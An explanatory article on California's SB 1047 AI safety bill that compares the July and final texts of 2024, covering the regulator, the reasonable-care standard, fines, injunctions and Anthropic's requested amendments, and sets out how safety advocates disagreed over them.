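# How SB 1047's August 2024 amendments divided AI safety advocates

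## What was SB 1047, and why was it amended in August 2024?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies training the most expensive AI models to test for and guard against catastrophic harms, such as a biological attack or the crippling of critical infrastructure. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

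On 15 August, two weeks before the final votes, Wiener accepted amendments that removed a planned regulator, lowered the legal standard for developers, restricted penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and dropped the perjury provision. Many safety advocates, the people and groups who wanted legislation to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, agreed that these changes weakened the bill but disagreed about how much that mattered.

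Some of those advocates had backed the bill from the start. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are usually outside organisations that promote it, while the legislator who carries it is called its author. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed the bill in a joint letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which argued that it would stifle innovation and give China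 the lead.

### What the bill required before August

The last version of SB 1047 before the August amendments dates from 3 July. Two weeks earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had reviewed each of the bill's duties in its analysis, *SB 1047*. The main duties were still in place in late July.

The duties applied only to developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model, meaning one trained further on new data, counted separately if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". In practice the bill concerned frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable and expensive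 systems.

What these developers had to prevent was "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text, defines it as harm of four kinds that a covered model causes or materially enables:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
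- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition leaves out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A chatbot that repeated a public chemistry textbook would not have exposed its maker to liability under the act.

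Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. In this protocol, the central part of the bill, the developer had to explain how it would test for and manage the risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard required a good deal of confidence but, under the bill's wording, not certainty. The developer then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review it every year.

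Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, put safeguards in place, and not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer had to certify its compliance annually and report within 72 hours any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model).

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the protocols, certificates and incident reports, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General. The Attorney General would have enforced the law in court. Civil penalties could have reached 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

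The bill also included provisions less central to its main purpose. It protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model, mandated uniform public pricing, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The privacy committee thought critics had misread much of the bill. It insisted that the bill created no licensing regime and that the shutdown requirement applied only to models a developer still controlled, so no one would have to build a kill switch into openly released software.

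### Negligence and injunctions

The dispute over the amendments centers on two pieces of ordinary law. Under negligence law, people must take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and must pay for the damage if they injure someone by failing to do so. A court usually decides whether someone took reasonable care after the injury, by asking which precautions were available and whether the defendant should have taken them. The prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful beforehand.

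An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. Unlike damages, it can come before anyone suffers harm. The Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, issued its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) after the August changes. The advisory gives the example of a judge ordering a developer to fix "an egregious vulnerability", or to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute the model commercially.

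### The changes of June 2024

Wiener had already narrowed the bill's scope before August, on 5 June, after the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributed the June change to industry groups' concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the bill closely, blamed lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (Zvi, 2024) and called the bill "severely weakened".

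The objection concerned the change from "or" to "and" in the definition of a covered model. Until June, a model counted if its training used 10^26 operations or if it was likely to match what that much computing would have achieved in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller and cheaper models would reach the 2024 level and come under the law. The June text required more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it each year, and the models just below the cost threshold become more capable.

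Zvi cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations might already cost only about $70 million on newer chips. At that price, a developer could use around 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied, so Zvi concluded that the computing threshold effectively no longer mattered. Zvi still hoped the practical loss would be small. The largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, and under the old text a developer whose model lagged behind the frontier could have claimed a "limited duty exemption" from most of the requirements anyway.

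Two weeks later the privacy committee removed that exemption. It also added third-party audits starting in 2028 and let the Frontier Model Division update the computing threshold, but not the $100 million floor, starting in 2027. A CalMatters transcript shows that Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing. The committee said, with some justification, that they clarified and strengthened the bill. By July, SB 1047 covered fewer models than the version the Senate had passed, but its rules for the models it still covered were somewhat firmer.

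### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills will cost the state. On 23 July Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. Its position was "support if amended", meaning it would support the bill only if the Legislature made a long list of changes.

Anthropic (2024) accepted much of the case for legislation. It expected AI models to become capable of catastrophic harm soon, and it did not believe private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier developers should have a safety protocol, the public should know how it works, and companies should have a reason to make it effective. Anthropic already had such a protocol, its Responsible Scaling Policy. After launching two products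 under that policy, it judged the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model.

Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action by the state against a developer before its model has hurt anyone. Under the July text, the state could seek large penalties if a developer's protocol fell short of the required standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research, and that officials could easily prescribe measures that burdened companies without reducing risk. It thought pre-harm enforcement might suit a mature industry with settled best practices. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting its scaling policy, and the first launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities.

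Anthropic argued that if the state judged protocols in advance, it would need an office to set the standards. It feared that this office, the Frontier Model Division, would have a vague mandate, wide discretion and no first-hand experience of building frontier models.

Anthropic made this argument as a company the law would have regulated, and its example proves less than it wanted. The trouble with its scaling policy is good evidence that detailed rules were hard to write in 2024, but weaker evidence that a state could not tell a serious protocol from an empty one.

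In place of advance enforcement Anthropic proposed deterrence, in a framework of three parts:

1. Developers would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state would police only honesty and transparency. It would check that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent whether they followed them.
3. After a catastrophe, a developer whose protocol fell short of best practice, in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

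Anthropic called the liability rule the core of the proposal and defended it by comparing AI models with laptops. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts do not blame the manufacturer, who had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can, at least in principle, train its model to refuse. On this view, the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them, and its published protocol is evidence of what it believed reasonable care to be. Anthropic also expected the approach to appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to spend money on risks they did not believe in but would risk liability if they were wrong.

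The detailed requests left the state slightly more power than the framework suggests. Anthropic would have allowed action before harm in three situations: when a company failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol, when it made materially false statements about one, and when there was an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety. Its other main requests were to:

- abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, raise the threshold for covered models;
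- make the quality of the protocol a factor in deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had used reasonable care;
- delete the rules on pricing and on identifying cloud customers;
- remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury";
- limit whistleblower protection to developers' own employees and to false statements about the protocol or failures to follow it;
- treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater;
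- allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident.

Anthropic promised to support the bill only if the Legislature adopted every amendment. If the Legislature adopted only some of them, the company wrote, "we may or may not support the bill".

### Why Wiener accepted changes

On 7 August the Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file. California's appropriations committees use this file to hold bills with significant costs and then decide on them together, and many bills go no further. A new state office was awkward to propose in a deficit year, as Wiener would have known from chairing the Senate Budget Committee.

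Shortly after the committee vote, Wiener explained the changes to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. He made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the size of the deficit, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Wiener also presented them as a response to advice from safety groups, academics, startups and developers, including Anthropic. The bill also faced pressure from Washington, where three Bay Area members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, had come out against it. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

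Wiener denied that he had given up the bill's substance. "I'm not interested in passing a symbolic bill," he told KQED. He said amendments that made the bill weak would have been unacceptable.

The concern about votes was plausible, though nobody can say how the July text would have fared. A bill of this kind needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, and the amended version got 48, so it would have failed with eight fewer.

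### From the committee vote to the veto

Published counts of the final votes differ. For the Assembly, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives 49 to 15, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists 48 in favour and 16 against. For the Senate, the same office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29 to 9, while the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives 30 to 9. The dates below follow FastDemocracy's legislative history.

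- **15 August 2024:** The Appropriations Committee approves the bill with Wiener's amendments, 11 to 3.
- **19 August:** The Assembly writes the amendments into the bill.
- **22 August:** The Assembly amends the text once more.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16.
- **29 August:** The Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30 to 9.
- **9 September:** The bill goes to Governor Newsom.
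- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes it.

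## What did the amendments change in the bill's text?

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, including the July text (the ninth) and the text sent to Newsom (the twelfth, dated 3 September). Comparing these two confirms the four changes that safety advocates argued about. It also shows that the amendments made it easier for the state to ask a court for an injunction, although the state could no longer fine a developer before any harm or imminent threat.

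The July wording below comes from LegiScan's *Bill Text: CA SB1047* (2024), and the final wording from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board approving its rules |
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
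| Fines on developers for safety violations | For any violation | Only after harm or theft, or with an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or theft, or with an imminent threat | For any violation, under the ordinary law of injunctions |
| Yearly compliance report | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General |

### From a new regulator to an existing agency

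The July text gave the Frontier Model Division a dozen duties. The division would have issued guidance, updated the computing thresholds and advised the Attorney General. Each year it would have reviewed developers' compliance reports and published a summary of its findings. It would also have published anonymised reports of safety incidents, charged fees to cover its costs and appointed a committee to advise the Governor on when an AI incident called for a state of emergency.

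The final text moved three of these jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin called them the Division's three most important responsibilities. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and had an interest in presenting the amendments favorably. The amendments eliminated most of the Division's other work. Developers would still have sent compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, but no state office would have had to review them every year or tell the public what they contained.

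The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division, and expanded it from five members to nine. In July it had one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, plus one appointee each from the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. The final version kept the open-source and industry seats and added experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker would choose two academics and the Rules Committee two other members. Nobody with a financial interest in a company the board regulated could serve, which would presumably have kept shareholders of frontier developers out of the industry seat. The agency's regulations and guidance needed the board's approval to take effect.

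Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, written by a critic who had opposed the bill from the beginning, argued that the Division still existed "in all but name". The state could still issue safety guidelines, which the critic expected to become rules in practice whatever their legal force. This is a fair point about the guidance. Both versions of the bill required developers only to "consider" it, but a company that ignored it would have struggled to persuade a court that it had been careful. However, "in all but name" poorly describes what happened to the Division's other planned functions, above all spotting violations for the Attorney General.

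### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In the July text, the reasonable assurance standard also applied to testing. A protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be good enough to give that assurance. The final text required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to take reasonable care in testing for that risk.

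If a developer runs every test that a sensible expert would run and the results are ambiguous, it has probably met its duty to test under the final text. Under the July text it would have had trouble complying, because ambiguous results give little assurance. Calvin defended the change, arguing that models can behave unexpectedly and that no one can foresee every harm. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard".

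The amendments kept a flat ban, separate from the bill's standard of care, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they changed its wording. The July version covered an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm, while the final version covered an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or "materially enable" such harm. The change would therefore have given less weight to a model's dangerous capability alone and more to the likelihood of actual harm.

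The ban became broader in another respect. The July version covered commercial and public use, but the final version covered any use other than training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. It would have barred a company from using a dangerous model for its own research, even if the company kept the model private.

The final text also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had used reasonable care:

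1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
3. how the protocol, both as written and as carried out, measured up against those of companies with similarly powerful models;
4. how well and how rigorously the developer studied, recorded and managed the risk of critical harm.

These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could also weigh other things. In July, the comparison with other developers appeared in model jury instructions that the Division was supposed to draft and California's Judicial Council could decline to adopt. The August amendments put it into the proposed law itself. The comparison would have put pressure on any developer that lagged behind its rivals, but it would have done little if all of them had written weak protocols.

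The *Hyperdimensional* critic believed Anthropic had wanted more than this, with the quality of a developer's protocol largely deciding whether it was liable after a disaster, but admitted that some people disputed this reading. Because the final text made protocol quality one consideration among several, the critic feared that frontier developers would in effect face strict liability, which applies even to harm they had taken proper care to prevent. That fear is hard to reconcile with the text, because a developer that could show reasonable care would have had a defence that strict liability does not allow. Anthropic had also asked in its July letter for protocol quality to be a factor in judging reasonable care, which is roughly what it got.

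### Fines and injunctions change places

The amendments did not change the formula for fines on developers. A first violation carried a maximum fine of 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and any later violation carried a maximum of 30 percent. The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing, even for developers that owned their chips. Both versions applied these fines only to violations on or after 1 January 2026.

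The amendments changed when the state could seek fines. Under the July text, a developer that broke any of its safety duties could be liable for the full 10 percent even if its model had never hurt anyone. The final text allowed the fine only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or if it constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

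The enforcement clause sets no minimum amount of harm for this condition, although Zvi's short version of the law ties fines to critical harm. One injury could have been enough if a violation of the act caused it. The theft of a model's weights could plausibly have been enough too, if it followed a developer's neglect of the cybersecurity measures that the act required.

The July text put almost the same condition on injunctions. A court could order a developer to modify a model, shut it down or delete it, but only if the model had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat. The final text removed the condition and stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies, though a court could still order either one as part of its power to grant any relief it considered appropriate.

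Calvin said this change simplified the bill and brought it closer to existing California law. Under that law, Calvin wrote, courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would have been "high but reachable when truly necessary". The state would still have needed to convince a judge that something serious was at stake, but would no longer have had to wait until someone was hurt or the danger was imminent.

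A few fines that did not require any harm also remained in the final text. The state could fine a developer under the existing Labor Code for retaliating against a whistleblower. It could also fine operators of large computing clusters for failing to check their customers, but these fines were much lower than in the July version, which had applied the percentage formula to operators too. The new limits were $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

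### One violation under both texts

Suppose a developer trains a model with $200 million worth of computing power and promises in its protocol to test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. In 2026, it releases the model without running the test. This violates the bill both before and after the amendments, because both versions required developers to implement their protocols as written. The maximum fine is 10 percent of the $200 million, or $20 million, rising to 30 percent, or $60 million, if the developer has broken the law before.

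| What has happened | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| No harm and no imminent threat | Fine of up to $20 million ($60 million for a repeat violation); no injunction | No fine; possible injunction, such as an order to run the test |
| Imminent threat to public safety | The same fine; possible injunction, including shutdown or deletion | The same fine, if the violation constitutes the threat; possible injunction |
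| $500 million in damage | The same fine; damages, possibly punitive; possible injunction, including shutdown or deletion | The same fine, if the violation caused the damage; damages, possibly punitive; possible injunction |

The two versions differ most in what the Attorney General could have done before any harm occurred. If a company skipped a test it had promised to run, the July version would have allowed a fine but not an injunction requiring the test. The final version would have allowed the injunction but not the fine.

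Under the final text, the Attorney General would also have had to connect the harm to the violation, a link the July text did not require for a fine. Suppose a company failed to run a required test for biological weapons risks, and its model then helped criminals attack a power grid, causing $500 million of damage. The company could argue that running the test would not have prevented the damage.

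Once harm has occurred, the fine matters much less, because the maximum for a first violation is 4 percent of $500 million, while a claim for damages could reach the full amount of the loss. Both texts also left other laws in force, so victims could still have brought ordinary negligence claims.

### From perjury to a signed statement

The July text required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate would have risked prosecution.

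The final text still required a yearly document with nearly the same contents, signed by an officer at the same level. The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might cause, assess the risk that the protocol would not prevent them, and explain how the company had checked its own compliance. But the document was now called a "statement of compliance" and went to the Attorney General.

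TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that such statements "do not have the same legal weight". Calvin was more precise, saying that the bill created no new criminal liability and that the statements would fall under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. Tech Policy Press (2024) described the amendment as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones, but the final text contains no separate fine for a false statement, so the legal risk of lying to the state would have come mostly from older laws.

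### What became stricter

Several of the August changes strengthened the bill, mainly by letting outsiders see more. The July version required developers to send their protocols to the Division but not to publish them. The final text required each developer to publish its protocol and give the Attorney General the unredacted version on request. Developers could redact passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential under other laws. They had to publish any materially changed protocol within 30 days.

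The rules on audits changed in three ways:

- Yearly audits by an independent third party would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers had to publish the reports, again with limited redactions.
- The Government Operations Agency had to write binding rules for auditors by the start of 2027. The Division would only have issued guidance. Because the audits began a year before that deadline, the first ones might have taken place without any binding rules.
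- The state could fine an auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in a report.

The change to safety testing is harder to classify. The July text required a developer to specify its tests before training began. Calvin argued that testing is iterative and that a company might not know so early which tests it would need. The final text required the protocol to set out a testing procedure before training. Before release, the developer had to record the actual tests and their results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The text required the developer only to keep the results, although Zvi's guide describes them as public. The public could have learned about them only through the published audit reports.

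The August amendments also narrowed an exception for public information, from anything publicly accessible elsewhere in the July version to what an *ordinary person* could reasonably find. Calvin gave the example of a model that helps someone release a biological weapon by piecing together obscure virology papers, as only an expert could. The harm would still count even if every paper were public.

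### Who answers for a modified model

Under the July text, whether a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model depended only on the number of operations used in fine-tuning, and whoever fine-tuned it took on all of a developer's duties. The final text also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. The Government Operations Agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. According to Calvin, a single person or company had to do the whole $10 million of fine-tuning to acquire any obligations, and existing law would stop groups from splitting the work to evade the rule.

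The $10 million floor protected people who adapt openly released models on modest budgets. Zvi says the original developer would be responsible for their versions, and the drafters surely intended that, but the final wording is defective. It defines a fine-tuned "derivative" of a covered model as a copy whose fine-tuning stayed within the limit on operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a version that someone fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of that kind. A court would probably have corrected the mistake, since the act required a liberal reading in line with its purposes.

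The final text also gave original developers some protection by excluding harms that their creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

### Which of Anthropic's requests succeeded

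Many of the amendments followed Anthropic's letter of 23 July. Some of its requests failed, and others succeeded only in part.

| Anthropic's request | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but the Government Operations Agency gained the power to issue safety guidance and rules for auditors |
| Make protocol quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
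| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Granted; existing criminal law still applied |
| Delete the rules on uniform pricing | Granted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted: a flat $10 million |
| Limit state action before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly granted: tighter limits on fines, but injunctions available for any violation |
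| Delete the customer checks for cloud computing | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Refused, apart from lighter duties for contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

For the cheapest covered models, which cost about $100 million to train, the flat $10 million fine-tuning threshold differed little from Anthropic's proposal of 10 percent of training cost. The gap would have grown with training costs, and for a $1 billion model, Anthropic's formula would have set the threshold at $100 million.

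When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster had to record the customer's name, business purpose and means of payment, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly.

The final text still protected whistleblowers who worked on critical risks as contractors or unpaid advisers, as well as the developer's own employees. They could report any breach of the developer's safety duties, or a dangerous model even if the act did not otherwise cover it. The amendments made an administrative concession by letting contractors use the developer's internal reporting channel instead of setting up their own.

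## Did the amended bill still bind frontier developers before a disaster?

Under the final text, frontier developers still had safety duties before any harm occurred, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce them at any time. But breaking those duties early no longer carried a fine, and no state office was responsible for looking for violations. Much of the argument among safety advocates was about how much the duties were worth without early fines or an office looking for violations.

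### Could the state act only after a catastrophe?

Within days of the committee vote, Carissa Véliz, a technology ethicist, posted a summary of the amendments that began by claiming the Attorney General could no longer sue companies for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, quoted her summary and agreed with it in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. He wrote that the bill was now basically usable only after something really bad had happened and no longer protected the public from obvious negligence.

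The bill that the California Legislature passed let the Attorney General sue over any violation of the act. It required harm or imminent danger for fines on developers, but not for the lawsuit itself. The Attorney General could therefore have sued over negligent testing before anyone suffered harm and obtained a court order, though not a fine. The threshold for fines was also far below catastrophe, since a single injury could have been enough.

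Marcus may have written before the amended text was published on 19 August, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which was meant to correct false claims about the bill, appeared on 27 September and contains the same error. According to the article, the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, which is wrong about both the right to sue and the size of the harm. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the bill for *The Nation*, correctly wrote that an imminent risk to public safety could justify a fine, but he gave the other ground as catastrophic harm, when much smaller harm would have been enough. The Future of Life Institute's advisory correctly described the rule as requiring actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Anyone who relied on the other accounts would have thought the bill weaker than it was.

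The "imminent risk" condition could have mattered a good deal for prevention, but the bill does not define it. If a developer had published a powerful model's weights without testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Attorney General could have argued that the danger became imminent on publication, because nobody can recall published weights. The developer would have answered that "imminent" means about to happen and that no one had yet tried to build a weapon, and a court could have accepted either argument.

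A narrower version of the criticism still holds. Zvi supported the amended bill but called the change a big compromise, and found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after large harms. Zvi thought direct enforcement had become much harder, especially early enough to prevent a disaster. That seems right. Under the final text, a careless developer that got lucky would have paid nothing, whereas fines before harm would have penalized the carelessness itself.

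The threat of damages could not fully replace those fines. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay for a $400 billion catastrophe, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid that catastrophe than to avoid a smaller one that would also bankrupt it. Preventing harms on that scale was a large part of the case for the bill.

But the fines that developers escaped were modest. In the earlier example of a $200 million model, a first violation would have cost the developer at most $20 million. A company that could afford such a model could probably have afforded the fine, and the bad publicity might have hurt it more.

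### What would a court need to see?

Lovely noticed that one of the amendments had widened the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. However, in Anthropic's second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the Attorney General "retains broad authority" to enforce the entire bill by injunction, even before any harm (Anthropic, 2024). He called this "substantially narrower" than the earlier system of pre-harm enforcement, but still a possible route to overreach.

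Lovely's and Amodei's descriptions can both be true, because Lovely was looking only at injunctions, while Amodei was looking at everything the state could do before harm, including fines. The word "retains" is misleading for injunctions, because the August amendments removed the earlier requirement of harm or an imminent threat.

Anthropic's complaint is fairly good evidence that the amended bill still let the state act before harm occurred. The company had asked in July for tighter limits on such action, and its lawyers had presumably studied what it got instead. A company facing a new law has some reason to overstate the state's powers, but Amodei's reading matches the text.

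Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, had called the bar for an injunction "high but reachable". The bar would have depended on which duty the developer had broken.

Compliance with some duties would have been easy to verify. The bill required a developer to publish a protocol, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Checking whether a developer had kept the promises in its own protocol would have been nearly as easy, because the bill required each protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether they had been followed. If a company had promised a test and skipped it, as in the earlier example, the Attorney General would have had a simple case.

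A company that followed a poor protocol would have been much harder to sue. The Attorney General would have had to show that the protocol fell short of reasonable care, and that the shortfall mattered enough for a court to step in. Experts for both sides would have argued about a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Few judges would have been eager to take a product worth billions of dollars off the market because of a disputed forecast.

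California law gives public authorities some help in getting an injunction before trial. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a waste site, a county wanted to stop a company from breaking an ordinance that expressly allowed injunctions. The California Supreme Court held that if the county would probably win at trial, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighed the harm to the company. The company could overcome that presumption by showing that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm.

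The same reasoning would probably have applied to SB 1047. A developer could easily have shown grave harm from an order to withdraw its main product, but not from an order to run a missing test or publish a missing document. Calvin's phrase therefore seems about right for a shutdown but too cautious for simpler orders.

Marcus also objected that legal action might take many years. This applies mainly to claims for damages, since courts can issue temporary injunctions long before a trial. Timing could still have been a problem, though. The developer had to publish its protocol before training began, so the Attorney General would have known roughly what it intended to do. But its first statement of compliance, with its assessment of the model's risks, was due up to 30 days after it first used or released the model. An injunction at that point could still have worked if the model ran only on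 the company's own servers, but it would have come too late if the weights were already on the internet.

### Could rich companies defeat "reasonable care"?

Marcus, who noted that he was not a lawyer, found the reasonable care standard "somewhat weak". He expected that companies worth billions or trillions of dollars might easily defeat it in court. He wrote that they might simply take the risk and let their lawyers "clean up the mess" afterwards, a phrase he took from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

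Brookings thought the change made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain. "Reasonable assurance" probably demanded more of developers, but it was a less established standard than "reasonable care", which courts have applied for hundreds of years. This partly answers Marcus. Expensive lawyers are useful under any standard, but they may be most useful under a new one, where they can dispute what the words mean as well as what the company did.

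But the gain in certainty was probably smaller than Brookings suggests. Centuries of cases about carriages, surgeons and factory machines do not establish how many tests for biological weapons risks are enough. Because the field had no settled practices, a well-funded developer could have found respectable experts to defend almost any choice that looked serious.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, doubted that the standard changed existing law much. He told Marcus by phone that the duty to take reasonable care already applied to AI developers "just like everyone else". He thought SB 1047 mostly clarified this, and that the clarification was valuable because the law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them.

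The legal premise is sound, because California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". The Senate Judiciary Committee noted this in its analysis of the bill. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the amended text, also says that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care.

Frontier developers have large legal departments and probably already knew about negligence law, but they could reasonably have been unsure whether they would have to pay damages when a criminal misused their model. Amodei's letter counted clarity on this point among the bill's main benefits. It said the bill would make clear that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and would tie their liability to the quality of their protocols.

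Even if the duty of care already existed, the amended SB 1047 would have made carelessness unlawful before any injury and allowed the Attorney General to go to court over it. An ordinary negligence claim needs an injury, and usually an injured person willing to sue. Ramakrishnan's description fits the bill's provisions on liability after a disaster, but fits the audits and published protocols much less well, since ordinary negligence law requires neither.

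The final text told courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of other developers, which would probably have raised standards at first. Amodei wrote in his letter that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted frameworks similar to the protocols in the bill, while some other companies had none and others had been vague about theirs. A company without a serious protocol would have compared badly with those three, and anyone could have made the comparison because the protocols would have been published.

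The longer-term effect is less certain. A developer whose protocol matched its rivals' could have cited that in its defence, so it would have had little legal reason to do better. It might even have had reason to promise less, because the Attorney General could have enforced each ambitious promise it made.

Under negligence law, a company can be liable even if it was as careful as the rest of its industry. The best-known American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

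Under SB 1047, low industry standards would have helped a careless developer in court but would not by themselves have excused it, because the court also had to weigh factors other than how the developer compared with its peers.

### Who would notice a bad protocol?

Without the Frontier Model Division, the Attorney General would have to rely on auditors, employees and interested outsiders to find violations to sue over.

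Before the amendments, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Vox that Anthropic was trying to "gut the proposed state regulator" and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe. He compared this to banning the US Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials for new medicines.

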